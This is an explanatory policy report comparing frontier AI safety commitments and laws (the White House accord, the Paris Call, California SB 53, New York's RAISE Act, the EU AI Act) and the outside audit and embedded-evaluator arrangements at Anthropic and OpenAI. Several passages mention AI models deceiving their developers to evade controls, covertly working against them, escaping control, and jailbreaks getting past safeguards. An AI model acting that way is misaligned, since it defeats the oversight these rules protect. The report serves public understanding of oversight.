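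The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No deadline applies to the auditor's work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

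The companies have agreed to publish only the roadmap. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require the findings to be published or given to the government. In Bovens's terms, the auditor is an outsider but the forum is still inside the company. According to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". That is closer to a compliance review than an adequacy review, because a weak control would pass if it worked as designed.

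Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common auditor nor a single way of testing, so companies can choose their own auditors and methods. There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, outsiders can easily check only whether six companies have hired an auditor by the end of the year.

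### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Sources disagree about who signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries, excluding Britain and Japan, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. Others can still join, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the total may change.

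Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed both of the 2026 pledges. Google, Meta and the United States signed neither, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

Developers who signed committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This would help outsiders compare results, which each company now reports in its own way.

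In one passage of the text, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. The passage specifically about developers is much weaker. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already picks its own testers and gives them four days could reasonably claim to be following existing practice.

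The commitment on incident reporting is even weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they did not set a deadline or name a body to receive reports. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale damage, but those promises do not bind developers. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc.

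The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork and goes further on sharing evaluations. But it includes no promise like Seoul's to set risk thresholds and to stop if a model exceeds them.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which the law defines by training compute and revenue.

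A large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities
- its safeguards, and how it decides whether they are adequate before a release
- its use of third parties to assess risks
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
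- its response to serious incidents
- the risks from models it uses only internally, including models that evade its oversight

The company must review the framework every year (ZwillGen, 2025). If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and discloses how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information it left out and why.

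California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It includes dangers such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. OpenAI's threshold for "severe" harm is much higher, so an event could fall well short of it and still count as catastrophic under California's law.

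Some information goes only to the state. According to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of them.

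The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So it's unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. Unless someone was hurt, that would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how much extra risk the deception showed.

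The law partly grants the "right to warn" that employees requested in 2024. It protects only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, even if their employer has broken no law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to act. The protection doesn't cover talking to the press. Coxon, who worked on pretraining and went public on X, would probably have been unprotected on both counts.

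SB 53 does not require an outside check. Only the attorney general can enforce developers' duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

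The amendments to New York's act removed the ban on risky releases and brought most of the text into line with California's. As in California, large developers must publish a framework, follow it and disclose information about new models. New York is stricter about timing, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee developers. The office can make rules to carry out the act and will publish an annual report. California has no body dedicated to supervising developers.

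The law still does not require an outside check. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the maximums the legislature originally passed.

### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. Developers of the most capable models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

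The act gives little detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of it. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the act, while those that don't sign must do so in another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

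Signatories to that chapter must write a framework and give the Commission's AI Office a copy within five business days of finalising it. Every framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Neither Anthropic's policy nor the Meta framework that METR surveyed covers all four, so the requirement goes beyond both. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must define and justify its criteria.

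A signatory must also send the AI Office a detailed report on each new model, normally by the time of release. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule does not require a death or injury, so it fits an incident like the Hugging Face break-in better than California's definition does, though a lawyer might dispute whether it applies to a model not yet on the market.

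The AI Act lets developers evaluate their models without outside help, but the Code requires independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In its report, the company must include any evaluators' findings or explain why there are none.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Californians may therefore be able to read more about a model than Europeans can, even though the AI Office knows more about it than California's attorney general does.

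The Commission also has more power than either American state. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If it finds serious risks, it can require the developer to reduce them, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for a single violation.

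### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

Before these laws, a developer that broke its own framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had misled customers or investors. California now requires developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the bill summary hosted by CalMatters. Failing to follow the published framework is itself a violation, so the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived or harmed.

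How well the state can enforce a framework depends on its wording. If a framework promises an outside laboratory ten days to test every new model for biological risk and the company gives it three, the attorney general can prove the violation by comparing the promised time with the time given. If the framework promises outside testing "where appropriate", the state has to argue that testing was appropriate in this case. If it leaves the decision to the chief executive, there is almost nothing to enforce. All three versions describe how the company approaches the use of third parties, as the statute requires.

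Developers can also choose which document to offer the regulator. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose. Anthropic had already published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, keeping its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitments in February 2026, it was therefore rewriting the voluntary policy. California's attorney general could argue that this policy also meets the law's broad definition of a framework, and the law's ban on false statements covers a company's claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. But Anthropic can reply that it said publicly which document it had written to comply with the law.

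The main argument for letting companies write the content is that detailed rules would go out of date quickly. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. If legislators had told developers to measure hacking ability with ExploitBench, the rule would have been useless within a year, once Astra got a perfect score. Developers also know more about their models than legislators do, and a fixed list of tests might encourage them to run only those.

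A law that makes companies keep their own commitments may be the most that a governor would sign. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk. He signed SB 53 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In New York, a ban on risky releases was dropped in negotiations with Governor Hochul.

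One argument against this design is that a law that punishes broken promises but tolerates vague ones gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that commits to specific tests and dates takes on more legal risk than a rival that commits to "holistic judgment". Another is that outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has complied, because the company writes both the public reports and the summaries it sends to the state. Unless an employee speaks up, the attorney general may never learn that the company skipped a test.

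SB 53 requires AI developers to write their own safety plans but does not provide for government inspections. American seafood processors have worked under a similar rule with more supervision since the 1990s. They must analyse the hazards in their own production, write a plan to control them and follow it. Federal inspectors visit the plants, read the records and can object to a plan that misses an obvious hazard.

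The penalties are also small. Anthropic raised about 81,000 times as much in its share sale as a $1 million fine would take. Several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit by the state would embarrass any company that markets itself as safe, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a release. SB 53 also doesn't prohibit developers from accepting too much risk. A company that published a reckless framework and followed it would comply with the law, as long as it covered the ten subjects and told the truth. California's legislators seem to have understood this. They wrote in their findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that the act aims to increase transparency and that collective safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

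The risk that rules will become outdated is a good reason not to name benchmarks in a statute, but it doesn't justify omitting a requirement for outside checks, because a duty to let a qualified outsider check the work still applies when the tests change. The European Code leaves the choice of tests and risk limits largely to developers but requires external evaluators in most cases. Its weakness is that it is new, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August.

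### The instruments compared

The rows for SB 53 and the RAISE Act show the duties of large frontier developers, and the European row shows those of companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter.

| Instrument | Status | What the developer publishes | What it reports to government | Outside check | Enforcement and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, since May 2024 | A framework with risk thresholds | Further detail "as appropriate" | Optional; must explain any outside role | None |
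| White House accord | Voluntary; deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | A roadmap for technical controls | No fixed duty | External auditor, who reports to the board | None |
| Paris Call | Voluntary, since 9 November 2026 | Capabilities, limitations, known risks and non-sensitive test findings | No fixed duty | "Where appropriate" | None |
| California SB 53 | Binding, since 1 January 2026 | A framework, and a report with each new model | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; summaries of internal-use risks | Optional; must disclose any outside role | Attorney general; $1 million per violation |
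| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incidents within 72 hours | Optional | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026; Code voluntary | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | The framework, a report on each model, and incidents within 2 to 15 days | Required by the Code, with two exceptions | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

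## How does an outside review work, and how independent are the reviewers?

The companies that signed the White House accord can decide what their auditors may see and which questions the auditors will answer, and those choices largely determine what a review can establish.

### One promise, five kinds of review

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test, before releasing a new model, whether the model could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon. It also promises to hold back any model that crosses a set threshold until adequate safeguards are in place.

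The simplest way to check that promise is to read what the company has published. A reader can confirm that each new model came with a report and that the report gives a result for biology. If the company released four models in a year and reported biological tests for three, the reader has reason to ask about the fourth. But a statement that a model "did not cross the threshold" could be based on a month of work by virologists or an afternoon with a multiple-choice quiz. Public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a long proposal for more rigorous outside checks.

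An outsider can also test the released model. A biology laboratory might ask it for help with dangerous procedures, count the refusals and look for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. This measures how the product behaves, but refusals hide the model's capabilities, and its answers don't show whether the company ran its own tests before the launch.

Testers with early access can learn more, because the company can give them a version with the safeguards switched off. But the company may keep changing the safeguards after they finish. When Britain's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood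 Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results hold outside the settings tested.

A compliance reviewer needs internal records, such as test logs, version numbers and the messages approving the launch. With these, the reviewer could establish that the biological tests finished a week before the release, that the testers used the same model that customers received, and that the executive who approved the launch had seen the results. The reviewer could not say whether the tests were any good, because a company could keep a promise to test before every launch by asking its model ten easy questions.

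*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes the case for such reviews and sets out six practical questions about them:

- who conducts the review
- what information the reviewer can use
- how the reviewer assesses compliance
- what becomes public
- how a finding of noncompliance affects development and release
- when the review takes place

The answers affect whether a review would catch a breach of the biological promise and whether the company would then act on it. An accounting firm can follow a paper trail but might not notice that a test was scientifically meaningless, while a biology laboratory would be better at judging the test and worse at checking the records. A reviewer who only reads documents may conclude that the tests took place, but one who also interviews the testers may learn that a manager cut them short. An annual review could discover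 a missing test eight months after the launch, when the company can only run it late or withdraw the model. If the company has not said beforehand what it will do about a breach, the finding may change nothing. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning reviews of this kind.

An adequacy reviewer asks whether the company's promises protect anyone. The reviewer checks whether the test questions are hard enough to distinguish a dangerous model from one that is only knowledgeable, whether the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would, and whether the safeguards would hold. The reviewer could conclude that the company did everything it promised and still has no good evidence that the model is safe.

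METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in this way. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, but it did not find that the risk was high. For a similar review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark where this private evidence had shaped its views. In an adequacy review that starts from the company's own report, though, the reviewer may never learn that a test was not run.

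Embedded evaluators have a better chance of finding out, because they work inside the company for months and could watch the biologists at work and read the arguments over whether a worrying result counts. They might discover that engineers had used the new model internally for weeks before the tests began, which a compliance reviewer would have had no reason to look for because the promise didn't forbid it. But embedded evaluators cannot prove that the company has hidden nothing from them, and they may have no power to stop a launch. Sharing an office with the company's staff for a year can also make it harder to write something that will embarrass them.

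### Four levels of confidence

Two auditors could ask the same question about the biological promise and deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At the lower levels, the auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it, while at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be cheating.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
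|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; decision records; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results; differences between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
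| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

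For the biological promise, an AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but would take the company's word that it planned to sell the same model. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the company's own biological tests, check that the released model matched the tested one, and read the records of the launch decision. An AAL-3 auditor would observe the launch decision as it was made. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

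They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the best anyone had achieved, and they thought the top two levels might become possible during 2027 if investment started soon. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if audits became standard, but they are frank about what the cheaper audits miss.

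Brundage and colleagues also explain that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still be wrong about the company. A flagship chatbot might pass every test for biological risks while a version adapted for a drug company, with looser safeguards, goes untested. The company might relax a filter a week after the audit. Thieves might copy the model's weights from a poorly defended server and run the model without any safeguards. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and to withdraw their conclusions when the facts behind them change.

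### Anthropic's three tiers

In mid-October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had embedded six METR employees in the company. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

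METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Since METR may report on practices as well as risks, it could in principle check both whether Anthropic follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

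METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but will also be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the bottom tier will investigate a narrow question and will need Anthropic's permission to publish.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, is in the bottom tier. It has the most specialised knowledge of biological risk of any outside reviewer, but the weakest right to speak about it. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. The company is also talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, and working on an arrangement for Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to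 test its models.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the signing came the same week California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, and that the company presented the agreements as support for its White House accord commitments. Thezvi reprints many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

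| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is still under discussion |
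| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Under its agreement, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that tough testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This work fits OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. METR has more freedom because, within the one training run it is reviewing, it can set its own priorities and look for failures that nobody at OpenAI has thought of.

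OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can propose names, and must send any follow-up about confidential matters through the company.

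Apollo could publish a claim made by an OpenAI employee, such as that the company had skipped a test, only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

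Thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest to doing so in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to begin a follow-on study of about eight weeks that would cover how test results influence model release decisions. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

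### Who chooses, who pays, who publishes

In all of these arrangements the developer chose the reviewer. A company that can do this can pick a lenient reviewer, or not renew the contract of a demanding one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping around. Anthropic's choice of METR is some evidence that it was not looking for a lenient reviewer. In May, METR publicly rejected the company's argument about automated research, and five months later Anthropic gave it the deepest access of any outsider.

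METR is also unusually careful about whose money it accepts. It is funded mainly by donations and does not accept funding from AI companies or gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. According to its website, its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and it earns a small income from advising the European AI Office. However, the companies it evaluates give it large amounts of free model use.

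Some critics think METR's funding still leads back to Anthropic. In September the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz uses a stake in Anthropic to help fund foundations that support METR, so that Anthropic's evaluator gains when Anthropic's value rises. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without verifying it. Forbes has reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, and Moskovitz says he gains nothing from it personally. METR's donor list, which is incomplete, does not include the two foundations Bass names, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving.

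The social ties are easier to confirm. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* describes several of METR's funders as closely linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to one of the movement's founders. The researcher Joe Benton had just moved to METR from Anthropic, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. None of this shows that anyone has influenced a finding. The interest that Bass alleges is also much weaker than a fee from the company under review, which is how financial auditors are normally paid. But the reviewers and the people they review belong to the same small community, and they may share assumptions that an outsider would question.

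METR depends more on access from developers than on money from donors. A donor cannot easily change a review, but a developer that dislikes one can decline to renew the arrangement, and METR would then lose the material that makes its work valuable. Other evaluators must also find funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

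The right to publish was the hardest part of the negotiations. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic then became more open. Reviewers may still have to leave out some of their most informative findings. After a long investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR disclosed that the company had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing parts. METR could warn readers about the gap, but they had to take its conclusions partly on trust.

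"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its arrangement with the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread.

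More money would not quickly solve this. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership, so six people at one developer equal about a quarter of that number. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the donations. Frontier developers often want to hire the people best qualified to review them.

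### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside reviewer also needs insiders who are willing to talk. In September 2026 OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security officers found that some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at the same hour. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account.

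Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the three researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. All three believe that OpenAI punished them for their views on safety.

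OpenAI's research leaders replied to the letter on 9 October, writing that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They insisted that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, which they said OpenAI encourages. They also agreed with much of what the letter asked for, including the use of outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full note, which does not specify the breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

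An outsider cannot settle this. Someone leaking trade secrets might use disappearing messages, but many careful people also use them every day. OpenAI may well have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the secrets at issue. If so, it could have shown that evidence to an independent person both sides trusted, but neither side has reported that it did.

One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and about six weeks later OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, although a narrow one. The effect on the remaining staff is harder to judge. Balesni said publicly that former colleagues were afraid the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders, but he was repeating private conversations and had his own dispute with OpenAI. Still, an engineer who knew about the dismissals would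 have good reason to speak to Apollo only through approved channels, which is better for a company than for a reviewer.

### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. The design of a model may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a reviewer who works with several companies might carry ideas from one to another, even without meaning to. Each extra laptop with access to confidential information gives spies another way to steal it. A published review of biological tests might also help people who want to make biological weapons.

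Brundage and colleagues answer that other industries handle similar risks. Companies show their books to financial auditors and their secrets to possible buyers. In a merger, a "clean team" sees the confidential material but takes no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, on monitored devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Keeping the test questions private would also help the evaluators, because the developer could not train its model to answer them.

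METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. Outside experts advise on its security, and METR tests and audits its defences at least once a year. Even so, it had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers first stole a key that gave access to public models and later methodically probed its public systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. Developers have had breaches too, and according to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies. More reviewers do add risk, but developers' secrets are at some risk even without them.

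Secrecy about architecture is harder to deal with, because architecture can directly affect safety. OpenAI's reasoning models write out their reasoning as they work, and staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour. The dismissed researchers had warned inside OpenAI that new designs could make models more capable but also harder to understand or control. Anthropic also withholds architecture from METR. Without that information, an evaluator can still notice that the written reasoning has become less informative, but may not find out why, or learn early enough that a planned design would make it even less informative.

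When a financial auditor cannot get the evidence it needs, it has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one, and investors treat that as a warning. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw a similar adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. A developer could still keep information secret, but it would get a worse report. METR's right to dispute redactions in public is a partial step in that direction.

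### Rules for the reviewers

The laws described so far govern developers, but California has also considered rules for the people who check them. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state designate private bodies, now usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits by people harmed by their AI. That protection would give developers a strong reason to let examiners in, but also to look for the most lenient one. If that examiner made a mistake, an injured person would find it harder to win compensation. The value of the scheme would therefore depend on how strictly the state supervised the IVOs. Amodei's call for licensed evaluators raises the same difficulty at the federal level.

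AB 1405 is more modest. Its 2025 text would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would make it easier to find auditors and complain about bad ones, but enrolling does not prove that an auditor is competent.

A California executive order of September 2026 deals with placing assessors on site at developers. A governor's order directs state agencies, so a private company would still have to admit an assessor only under a statute, a contract or its own consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have consented, on terms they negotiated themselves.

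Brundage and colleagues would go much further, requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between a developer and an audit body, in either direction. At METR, the cooling-off period could keep people who recently left a developer from doing the work they know best, so it would make reviewers more independent but, for a few years, even scarcer. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed the act after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that in 2000 had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit. The act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A comparable rule for AI would probably force Accenture to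 choose between evaluating Claude and helping to sell it.

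## How do the demands grow with a developer's size?

Rules for auditors matter only where a developer must be audited, and lawmakers mostly decide that by the developer's size. They measure size by training compute, revenue or spending on AI, and a company can be large by one measure and small by another.

### What the measures stand for

Training compute stands in, roughly, for what a model can do, and a developer can calculate it in advance.

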